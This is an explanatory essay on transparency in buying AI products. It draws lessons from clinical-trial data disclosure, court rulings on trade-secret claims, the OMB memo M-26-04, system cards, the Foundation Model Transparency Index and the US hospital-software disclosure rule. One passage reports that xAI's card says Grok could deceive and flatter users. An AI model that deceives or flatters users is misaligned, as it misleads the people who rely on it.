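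Ferran and Nevitt reviewed 13 research projects that had used study reports obtained before the publication policy, and asked the researchers whether they could have done the same work with reports redacted under the policy. Everyone who replied said some or all of the work would have been impossible without the narratives or patient-by-patient listings. None objected to anonymisation itself. These projects were not typical, since most had changed the conclusions about a drug, and the question was hypothetical. The duloxetine findings are stronger evidence because they identify specific events that a reader would have missed.

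Deleting a narrative is easier than rewriting it so that nobody can recognise the patient, and a company gains nothing from the extra effort. The agency's guidance requires companies to consider how useful the anonymised report will be, but it doesn't define usefulness.

AI products are likely to have a similar problem. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the conversation is the best evidence of what went wrong, but it is also private. A vendor could reasonably refuse to hand over the raw text, but it could still share a version that replaces names with consistent stand-ins and shifts all the dates by the same amount, so that a reader can follow the order of events.

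### The US reporting law and its missing fines

Congress passed a law in 2007 that gives the sponsors of certain trials a year to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. The year starts when the researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The law left it unclear which trials it covered, and a clarifying regulation did not take effect until 2017. Results from the first trials under the new rules were due in January 2018.

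DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, tracked the whole registry from March 2018 to September 2019. By the end they had identified 4,209 trials due to report results. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

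The researchers left out any trial whose status was in doubt. Some of the doubt arose because the registry withholds, as commercially confidential, whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug. Outsiders therefore can't always tell whether the law applies.

After adjustment for differences between the trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals. US government trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. This is evidence against the idea that companies hiding bad results account for most of the reporting gap. However, once a company's trial had missed the deadline, it was more likely than other trials to stay unreported. This could mean that companies report routinely but sometimes withhold results they dislike, though other explanations are possible.

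Sponsors posted many of their results shortly before the deadline, so the deadline seems to have had an effect even without fines. It was not enough to get all results posted on time.

#### How the regulator used its powers

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. It first sends a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem. If that fails, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before the FDA can impose a fine. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021.

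The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices shows no fines. It shows a response letter within about ten months for each of the six notices from 2021 to 2024. Formal notices seem to get a response, but the FDA has sent very few.

One reason is that FDA staff have to search the files on each trial to establish whether the law covers it, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026). TranspariMED, which campaigns for the release of trial results, blames bad drafting of the law. Another campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, formally petitioned the FDA to impose fines. The FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to make its pre-notices public, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes.

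On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent automated emails to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not finished the registry's quality checks. It told the magazine *Undark* that it chose this method because formal case-by-case review takes more resources. FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. An independent tracker that TranspariMED cites put the share at 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 2019 figure of 36%, although the methods differ.

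The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Lawyers Wicks and Clissold, who work in this field, think most failures have more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. The poor record of government trials gives their view some support. Either way, doctors don't have the results they need, and a rule that punishes only deliberate concealment would miss most of these cases.

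Some critics of the March messages wanted immediate fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that in October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex.

### What the FDA withholds and what it releases

Sponsors post only tables of results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Doshi and Jefferson note that the FDA also receives full study reports but, with few exceptions, treats them as confidential and refuses to release them under the US Freedom of Information Act. A 2019 Supreme Court ruling has since made it easier for US agencies to withhold business information. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk cite a study from 2018 and 2019 in which German, Finnish and Polish regulators refused access to study reports for nationally approved medicines on grounds of confidentiality, although the EMA was releasing the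 same kind of document.

In January 2018 the FDA announced a pilot to publish parts of the study reports on newly approved drugs if the companies agreed. Only one drug took part, Janssen's prostate cancer treatment Erleada, and the FDA ended the pilot in March 2020. Companies had little to gain by volunteering. A buyer who asks AI vendors for optional disclosures should expect similarly low participation, unless disclosure earns marks in the tender.

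The FDA has been more willing to release documents it wrote itself. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter that lists the problems. For decades it kept these letters confidential, and investors and doctors had to rely on whatever the company chose to announce. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of them, for products it later approved. That September it released another 89, for pending or withdrawn applications. It also said it would publish new letters soon after sending them.

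FDA staff (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new trial to test safety or effectiveness, but the companies mentioned only 19 of these requests. An authority that assesses an AI product could likewise publish its own conclusions while keeping the vendor's files confidential. Buyers would learn the authority's concerns, though they couldn't check its reasoning against the evidence.

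### Study 329 and the remote desktop

Drug companies also let researchers work with individual patients' data through shared platforms. By 2016, 12 companies were using one called ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. A researcher submits a proposal and, if reviewers accept it, usually analyses the data on a controlled computer system without receiving a copy, an arrangement AI developers would call structured access.

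Study 329 shows how such an arrangement can work and still obstruct the research. In this 1990s trial, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, compared its antidepressant paroxetine with an older drug, imipramine, and with placebo in 275 depressed adolescents over eight weeks. The 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They used the study report from the company's website, patient data that they requested through the platform, and the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress. They found that neither drug worked better than placebo:

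| Treatment | Average fall in depression score |
|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 10.7 points |
| Imipramine | 9.0 points |
| Placebo | 9.1 points |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Patients on paroxetine had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and patients on imipramine had more heart problems. The 2001 article had placed suicidal events under the heading "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean mood swings.

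The researchers needed the doctors' forms to find out what headings like that one covered. GSK let them view the forms only through a remote desktop, and in about 1,000 hours they got through a third of them. GSK could truthfully say that it had given access to everything, but the remote desktop limited how much anyone could read.

Two members of the team had worked as experts for people suing over paroxetine, so a repeat count by a second team would be useful. Repeating the count through the remote desktop is laborious, which makes both the reanalysis and the original article harder to check.

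### Contract terms that address these failures

An AI buyer can deal with most of these problems in the contract. In practice, the EMA had no deadline for sending its last batch, while American sponsors had a deadline but faced no penalty that the FDA was willing to use. A buyer can set a deadline for the complete file and hold back part of the price until it arrives. This works better than a fine because nobody has to investigate or prove a breach.

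The vendor will usually make the redactions, since it knows the material. The contract should let a neutral person check both privacy and commercial redactions against the original. It should also state what an assessor may do with the material, such as search it, copy extracts and run their own analysis. If the vendor insists on its own viewing system, the buyer can ask to try it on a sample file before signing, since an hour's trial would probably have exposed the problems with GSK's system.

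Finding people to read what the vendor hands over is harder. Ferran and Nevitt describe a 2016 survey that asked Cochrane review authors, whose work is assessing medical evidence, whether they used documents from regulators. The EMA had opened its files six years earlier. Only 10% of the 156 who replied had used or requested any such documents, 85% had never considered it, and 12% claimed to know where to find them. The survey went to 7,181 people, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so actual use may have been even lower.

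A city that buys a chatbot is unlikely to have anyone on staff with comparable training. It should decide who will read the evidence, and pay for their time, before deciding how much to ask for. If it can afford a specialist for one week, it should ask for no more than the specialist can read in that time.

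## Court rulings on secrecy claims for medicines and purchased software

What a company must prove to keep safety information secret depends largely on who would read it. A company may be entitled to withhold a document from the public but still have to show it to a judge or an opponent's expert. Nearly all the drug cases concern disclosure to the public, because regulators already held the trial reports and the companies did not dispute their right to them. Most of the software cases began when someone lost a job, a contract or their liberty and wanted to know how a program had evaluated them.

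### Secrecy from the public: AbbVie and InterMune

In 2012 someone asked the European Medicines Agency for three study reports on Humira (adalimumab), an anti-inflammatory drug that AbbVie sells. The agency agreed in January 2013 to release them. AbbVie argued that the reports were entirely confidential and asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. InterMune brought a similar suit over its lung drug Esbriet.

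Both companies also asked for interim orders to block release until the court ruled, because a released document cannot be made secret again. The president of the General Court granted the orders in April 2013. The European Medicines Agency said it regretted them and would keep releasing other documents, deciding case by case on requests similar to the contested ones.

The agency appealed, and in November 2013 the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the AbbVie order. A company seeking such an order must show that serious and irreparable damage is likely, and AbbVie had not done so. He added that the company would have to prove this for specific information, and that an order could cover only that information.

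AbbVie then stopped claiming that everything was secret and proposed redactions. The agency accepted some and rejected others, AbbVie withdrew its suits, and the agency released the redacted reports in 2014. InterMune also lost its interim order on appeal and chose not to argue for a new one. Reports differ on whether it dropped the whole case. Pharmafile's *InterMune drops EMA lawsuit over data release* (2014) reported that it had. *A surprising development in the case of InterMune vs the EMA* (Murray, 2014), published the same day, reported that InterMune had dropped only the request for an interim order and still wanted a ban on release. Neither company's litigation produced a ruling on whether a study report is confidential.

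The agency told PMLive that AbbVie's redactions were "very limited" and did not affect the readability of the reports. The European Ombudsman, by then Emily O'Reilly, obtained the unredacted versions and disagreed. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* describes how she put 75 questions to the agency about individual passages. The usual reason for a redaction was that the passage was relevant to an ongoing development programme, although the reports dated from 2007 at the latest. By the time the agency answered, it had released most of the hidden text to other people who asked for it. She doubted the reasons for four sets of redactions that remained:

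| Passage still blacked out | Reason the agency gave | The Ombudsman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Two measurements in the procedure for handling blood samples | The procedure was commercially confidential | AbbVie seemed to have released very similar measurements |
| Results for subgroups of patients | AbbVie would use them to work out dose adjustments | The tables compared patients on the same dose |
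| Results of tissue examinations | They would reveal work on a new dosing schedule | The tables compared points in time, not doses |
| Batch numbers | They could reveal where and when the company made the drug | Every box on sale carries one |

The subgroup results could matter to patients. The published text reported no clinically important differences between certain subgroups, but the Ombudsman thought the hidden numbers suggested otherwise for at least some of them.

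The agency and AbbVie had agreed on the redactions between themselves, and the secrecy claims covered less each time someone else asked about them. O'Reilly suggested that companies should file a schedule of which redacted passages they will release later and what event will trigger the release. This would work well for AI vendors. For example, a vendor that withholds a list of attacks because they still work could commit to releasing the list once it has fixed the weakness.

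### PTC and MSD: no blanket secrecy for trial reports

PTC Therapeutics sells Translarna for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that affects boys and young men. The European agency's experts first advised against approval because PTC had not shown that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. After re-examining the application, they recommended conditional approval, which allows a drug to be sold before the full clinical data are available. In July 2015 another drug company asked for the report on the main trial.

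PTC told the agency that the entire report was confidential and refused to mark particular passages. The agency therefore made its own redactions, removing batch numbers, details of laboratory methods, references to PTC's discussions with the American regulator about the trial's design, and dates that might identify patients. It decided to release everything else, and PTC sued.

PTC wanted the judges to recognise a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an authority refuse a whole class of documents without examining each one. It argued that EU medicines law already determined what the public could see, that companies would be less frank with the regulator if their files might become public, and that competitors would profit from its investment. It also argued that the agency was still deciding on the drug, since the approval was only conditional.

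The General Court (2018) ruled that judges must apply such presumptions strictly, because they are exceptions to the duty to examine each document. Every earlier case that established a presumption involved documents from the file of a proceeding that was still under way. PTC lost, as did MSD Animal Health, which wanted to keep toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine secret.

Both companies appealed. Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, notes that the Court of Justice departed from the opinion of its own adviser, Advocate General Hogan, when it ruled against them in January 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) sets out what a company must now do:

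- It must identify the passages whose release would harm it.
- It must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them, so that a judge can see how release would foreseeably damage its commercial interests. A general warning that someone might misuse the data is not enough.
- It must do this before the agency decides. PTC and MSD submitted witness statements afterwards, and the judges treated them as irrelevant.

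These judgments protect an authority that wants to release documents. They are less useful against one that wants to withhold them, because the Court said that an authority may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but does not have to. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk also cite the legal scholar Kim, who found that no clear test yet existed for which parts of a report count as commercially confidential.

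PTC lost at both levels, but the courts suspended release in July 2016, and the final judgment came four and a half years after the request. Buyers can avoid part of this delay by copying the Court's rule on timing. The contract could require the vendor to give its reasons for each redaction when it delivers the document, and let the buyer ignore any reasons given later.

### Canada: confidentiality that ends on a fixed event

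In 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian girl died of a heart attack after taking the prescription drug Prepulsid. Her father campaigned for stronger protection against side effects, and in 2014 Parliament passed the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act, known as Vanessa's Law. The act lets the health minister disclose a company's confidential business information to certain people in order to protect or promote health. It also lets the government set by regulation when such information stops being confidential.

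Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, used the first power before the government had used the second. He asked Health Canada, the national regulator, for unpublished trial reports on three human papillomavirus vaccines and two influenza drugs in Tamiflu's class. Health Canada agreed on condition that he sign a confidentiality agreement, which would have stopped him from publishing what he read. He refused and went to court.

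In *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court found that Health Canada had acted unreasonably by applying a policy of always requiring confidentiality, without weighing the specifics of Doshi's request. Parliament had considered making confidentiality compulsory and declined, so the policy reversed Parliament's choice. Health Canada had also ignored Doshi's constitutional right to freedom of expression. The judge accepted that confidentiality might be a proper condition for some information. But he saw no principled reason to apply it to trial results that Parliament intended to make public, and he ordered Health Canada to hand them over.

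A confidentiality agreement does less harm to a buyer than to a researcher. A city deciding whether to use a chatbot can read the test results, keep them confidential and still decide well. But the agreement stops a researcher from warning other people about the results, and it stops a city from comparing them with its neighbours.

The regulations followed in March 2019. Under Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), trial information in a company's application remains confidential during the review. It stops being confidential when Health Canada approves the drug or finally rejects the application, or when the company lets the deadline for fixing a deficient one pass. Health Canada may then release it without telling the company or asking its consent. There are two exceptions:

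- information that the company did not use to support the proposed use of the drug
- descriptions of tests, methods or assays (laboratory measurements) that only that company uses.

Researchers worried that companies would stretch these exceptions. Health Canada replied that the second covers only the description of a method, not the clinical results a company obtained with it. The same distinction would work for AI vendors, who could keep their private test questions secret but would have to disclose the scores.

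Canada's rule avoids the European argument about harm, because after the final decision a company can't keep trial results secret by showing that release would hurt it, unless an exception applies. The regulations cover applications from before 2019 as well as new ones. Parallel regulations apply to medical devices in the two highest risk classes, which would include any AI diagnostic software in those classes.

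Brennan (2019), in *Health Canada's Public Release of Drug, Device Clinical Data Picks Up Steam*, reported that Health Canada published the files of only one drug and one device in its first five months of releasing clinical data. By early September it had added eight drugs and three devices. It also told industry that it did not intend to release patient-by-patient listings, the kind of record that revealed the uncounted side effects of orlistat.

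### The United States: a custom of secrecy carries more weight

The US Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal agencies' records. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information obtained from someone else. For decades, courts generally required proof that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

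The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much individual shops received in payments from the federal food-aid programme. Lower courts ordered release, and a trade association for the shops appealed. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six justices held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They left open whether information given without such an assurance can also qualify.

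Justice Breyer, joined by two other justices, thought the old test too strict but wanted proof of genuine harm to the owner's business, beyond embarrassment. Without that requirement, he argued, a company and an agency could withhold information from the public whenever both preferred secrecy.

Congress had already partly addressed his concern. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may withhold information under an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied this test to trial reports in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). The case concerned Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which its maker Sarepta had tested in two trials on the same 12 patients. Reviewers in five FDA offices unanimously recommended against approval, but the head of the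 agency's drug centre overrode them.

Charles Seife, a science writer, asked for the records in December 2016 and sued the following May. The FDA then produced more than 45,000 pages, with some passages of the study reports blacked out. The government and Sarepta argued that the exemption protects confidentiality itself, so any release would count as harm. The judges rejected this because the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests. They still upheld the redactions because they accepted that release would foreseeably harm those interests.

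Courts usually decide such cases on written statements from the agency and the company. The requester has to contradict those statements without having seen the redacted passages. Seife obtained some of the redacted text during the case, after the trial judge ordered Sarepta to recheck its redactions for information that was already public.

Even if a company has proved that disclosure would harm it, the EU's access regulation requires the release of commercially sensitive information when there is an overriding public interest in it. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such clause, so the public's interest in the dispute inside the FDA over whether Exondys 51 worked could not outweigh Sarepta's interests.

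Under *Argus Leader*, a federal agency that buys AI can weaken a vendor's later secrecy claim by telling bidders that it may publish their safety test results. The vendor then can't say that it supplied the results under an assurance of privacy. This might not be enough, because the Supreme Court left open whether such an assurance is required, so the agency should also get written consent to publication. States and cities have their own public-records laws, with different tests for secrecy.

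### Secrecy from an opponent in court

A court can issue a protective order that lets one side in a lawsuit read a document without making it public. The order names who may see the document, limits how they may use it and exposes them to punishment if they pass it on. A company that objects to disclosure therefore has to explain why such an order would not protect it.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) was about TrueAllele, the DNA-analysis program whose source code courts have usually declined to open. Prosecutors in New Jersey had used it to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting. Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert to examine the code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence. The developer, Cybergenetics, called the code a trade secret and would let the expert inspect it only under restrictive terms. The trial judge sided with the company.

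The state's appeal court reversed that decision and ordered disclosure under a protective order. A defendant must show a particular need for the code, and the court listed what a judge should consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for disclosure, including support from expert testimony
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for instance with a protective order
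- any other factors special to the case.

The public did not see the code, which remained a trade secret. The company lost only the power to decide alone who could check its program and on what terms. *Pickett* binds only New Jersey courts, and it concerned a murder charge, where the defence has the strongest case for being allowed to test the evidence.

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. SAS treated the formulas and code as trade secrets. Neither the teachers nor the district had them, so the district could not check disputed scores.

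In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas let the teachers' claim go to trial. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public body takes away a protected job, and the judge thought a jury could find the procedure unfair if teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He did not order SAS to publish anything, and wrote that if the secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to strike down the district's policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

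SAS kept its secret, but its customer could no longer use the product for its main purpose. A public body that buys software to make decisions about people takes on the same risk unless the contract gives it enough information to explain and correct individual results. It can reasonably raise this risk with vendors during negotiations, because a product the buyer cannot lawfully use is worth little to either of them.

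In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York also ordered OpenAI to give a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the New York Times and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The judges did not accept that users' privacy required this, because identifying details would be removed and a protective order was already in place. The dispute was not about safety, but the ruling makes it harder for a developer to argue that it can never share conversation records safely.

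### Secrecy from an authority

Secrecy claims have been least successful when the information would go to a judge or regulator. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused someone a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit as too poor. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. The customer asked for it, and Dun & Bradstreet replied that its method was a trade secret.

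The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, and the company did not necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general rule that trade secrets override the customer's right to an explanation.

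Dun & Bradstreet could therefore still keep its method from the customer, but only if someone independent had looked at it and agreed.

The right in the Austrian case belongs to the person the system assessed. A phone company that bought the credit score could not use that right to inspect the vendor's model, and the other rulings do not give an ordinary buyer such a right either.

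## Documents that vendors write about their own systems

An ordinary buyer has no legal right to inspect a vendor's model, so most buyers start with the documents the vendor has written about it. Some of these are already on the vendor's website, and a buyer can ask for others in the tender. The US federal government now has a standing rule on what its agencies must request.

### What US federal agencies must ask for

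On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". Its aim is for the language models that the government buys to be truthful and politically neutral.

The memorandum doesn't cover safety in general, so an agency can follow it fully without learning whether a model leaks personal data, helps someone build a weapon or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The part on truthfulness is the most relevant to safety. Under it, a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate when reliable information is missing.

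Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model, including when the model is only one part of a larger product:

| What the agency requests | What it usually contains | How a buyer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's account of appropriate and inappropriate uses | To check that the planned use is allowed |
| Model, system or data card | A summary of training, known risks and safeguards, and test scores | To see which risks the developer tested for |
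| Resources for users | Tutorials and developer guides | To train staff and set the product up properly |
| A way to give feedback | An inbox or a named contact | To report untruthful or biased answers |

The card is the only one of the four likely to contain test results. Vought notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card, and he doesn't require all three. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that many developers already publish at least some of this information, so an agency that asks only for the minimum may receive little beyond what is already public.

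An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that models serving the public might. These requests should stay close to the two aims. His examples include:

- what the developer did in training that affects accuracy, and whether any of the training took place abroad
- the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and the kinds of answer that filters block
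- the results of the vendor's bias tests, with the method, and its scores for accuracy and honesty
- tools for adjusting the model, comparing it with others or tracing the sources of an answer
- any filters, instructions or further training added by a vendor that did not develop the model.

The last request is especially useful to a buyer at the end of a supply chain, because an integrator can answer it without the developer's help. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, but a city can copy the list.

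Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Most buyers lose nothing by following this advice, because a procurement office can't tell how often a model fails by looking at its weights. A vendor asked for its most valuable asset may also become less willing to share anything else.

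Two footnotes make the memorandum more useful for safety than its aims suggest. In one, Vought lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, as long as the tender includes the relevant criteria. In the other, he tells them to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product already under contract. Buyers at techUK's workshop had complained about such additions.

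#### What happens if the vendor doesn't comply

Crowell & Moring warn that a vendor who fails a requirement that the agency has made material to payment could lose the contract, be banned from government work, and be liable under the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The falsehood must have mattered to the payment, so marking a requirement as material strengthens the government's case, though a court can still find that it wasn't.

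Threatening to withhold payment gives a buyer little leverage when the price is tiny. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) notes that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok model to the government for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a similar contract for $1. Those companies presumably wanted government users more than the money, so losing eligibility would hurt them more than losing the fee.

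Hickok, who works for an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI procurement, also objects that vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier memorandum from the same office requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but M-26-04 does not mention it. M-26-04 also sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so one vendor can send a hundred pages and another two. M-26-04's list of optional requests partly addresses this, because an agency can ask for test methods as well as results. But the agency has to know enough to ask, and the results still come from the vendor.

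Agencies must put the requirements into new contracts. They must add them to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending those contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. The General Services Administration's separate contract clause for language models does not depend on that date.

### What system cards contain and leave out

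Developers choose what goes into a system card and when to publish it. Hickok reports that xAI released Grok 4 without one. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged that the model could deceive users, flatter them and show political bias, but gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about these problems. The card for the next version, Grok 4.1, did not contain the word "bias". A reader can't tell from that card whether xAI fixed the bias, stopped testing for it or just stopped writing about it.

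OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a 2025 model, describes the training data in one sentence, which lists public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and material from users and from people hired to produce it. Those categories cover almost any data a company could use, so a city can't tell from them whether the model learned from current building codes or from twenty-year-old forum posts.

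Cards are more informative about tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers tended to run many tests of their main models' capabilities and risks, and to publish results. But they often explained little about their methods, and often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outside evaluators assess a model before release.

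None of the 13 companies in that study adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions can answer them from memory and may do much worse on new ones. A high score on a well-known public test is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on questions the developer could not have had.

The companies also disclosed little about what happened after release, such as how people used the models and with what effect, so a card mostly describes a model as it was before release.

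#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The study behind these findings is the most systematic attempt to compare what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities list 100 facts that a developer could publish about a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other products are built). The facts cover the model itself, its distribution and use, and the inputs to it, such as data and computing power. The researchers give a developer one point for each fact it discloses in enough detail, then let it respond.

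| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in the table's scores in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies earn points by publishing facts in the reports they wrote for the index. Scores fell in 2025 partly because the researchers changed many of the 100 facts they measured and scored several companies for the first time.

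But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score put it among the top three. Wan and colleagues also found that Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon's fell by only two. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not write a report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Companies that wrote one tended to score higher, so a low score can reflect a lack of effort as well as a decision to keep secrets.

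IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest, earning about five times as many points on average for the inputs to their models. Business customers may have asked for the information, or these companies may have less to hide from copyright holders. Either way, their disclosures make it harder for a competitor to argue that no company could publish this information and stay in business.

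The index awards points for disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a dangerous model. The 2025 scores also cover models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. A buyer should therefore use the index to prepare questions for vendors, not to choose between them.

### The US disclosure rule for hospital software

The US health department (HHS) once specified the facts that vendors had to disclose, as Hickok wanted the budget office to do. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has run a certification programme for electronic health records since 2010. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. When HHS (2023) announced the disclosure rule in December, it said that more than 96% of hospitals used certified software,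 so a condition of certification could reach nearly every hospital.

From January 2025, certified software had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool that came with it, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the facts covered who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and, as Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023) explains, keep the facts up to date.

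Facts like these can expose a fault without revealing any code. In a letter defending the rule, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of a tool that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The tool measured medical need by patients' health costs. Black patients tended to have less access to care, and therefore lower costs, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. A hospital that knew the tool relied on costs could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need.

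The rule had a gap for tools made by other companies. ONC had proposed that software should tell users clearly when information about such a tool was unavailable, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency as saying that it did not adopt this. A hospital might therefore get a full account of its record supplier's own sepsis alert without being told that the same information was missing for another company's alert.

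#### Why ONC decided to remove it

In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed to abolish it, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. According to the California letter, ONC said that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the facts, and that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened them. It also said that the expected savings had not appeared, that other healthcare technology companies did not have to disclose the same things, and that removing the duty would encourage innovation.

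California replied with the results of an inquiry it had opened in 2022. Many hospitals told investigators that important information was proprietary and that they relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. The state also cited a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology firms, in which about 90% of roughly 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. The American College of Physicians (2026) suggested a replacement with more oversight for riskier tools.

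The two sides were partly talking about different things. ONC had no evidence that people used the disclosures. California had evidence that hospitals wanted information, but its inquiry began more than two years before the disclosures existed. People who say transparency is important may also never open a model card. Neither kind of evidence measures whether the 31 facts changed what a hospital bought.

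In its argument about busy clinicians, ONC also seems to overlook the people most likely to use the facts. A doctor on a night shift has no reason to read about training data, but the hospital committee that decides whether to switch on the sepsis alert does. Nonalgorithmic reports that some public comments made this point. A large majority of comments opposed the removal.

#### Where the rule stands

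ONC published the final rule on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that ONC had scaled back its plans considerably, but it did not scale back its plans for AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. The revisions delete the 31 facts and the duty to manage a tool's risks. The expected savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, so they do not show what the disclosures cost.

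The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. Until then, hospitals can save copies of the facts their software displays, so they have a record to compare with later versions. After that, they will have to negotiate for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into purchase agreements and require them again with every model update.

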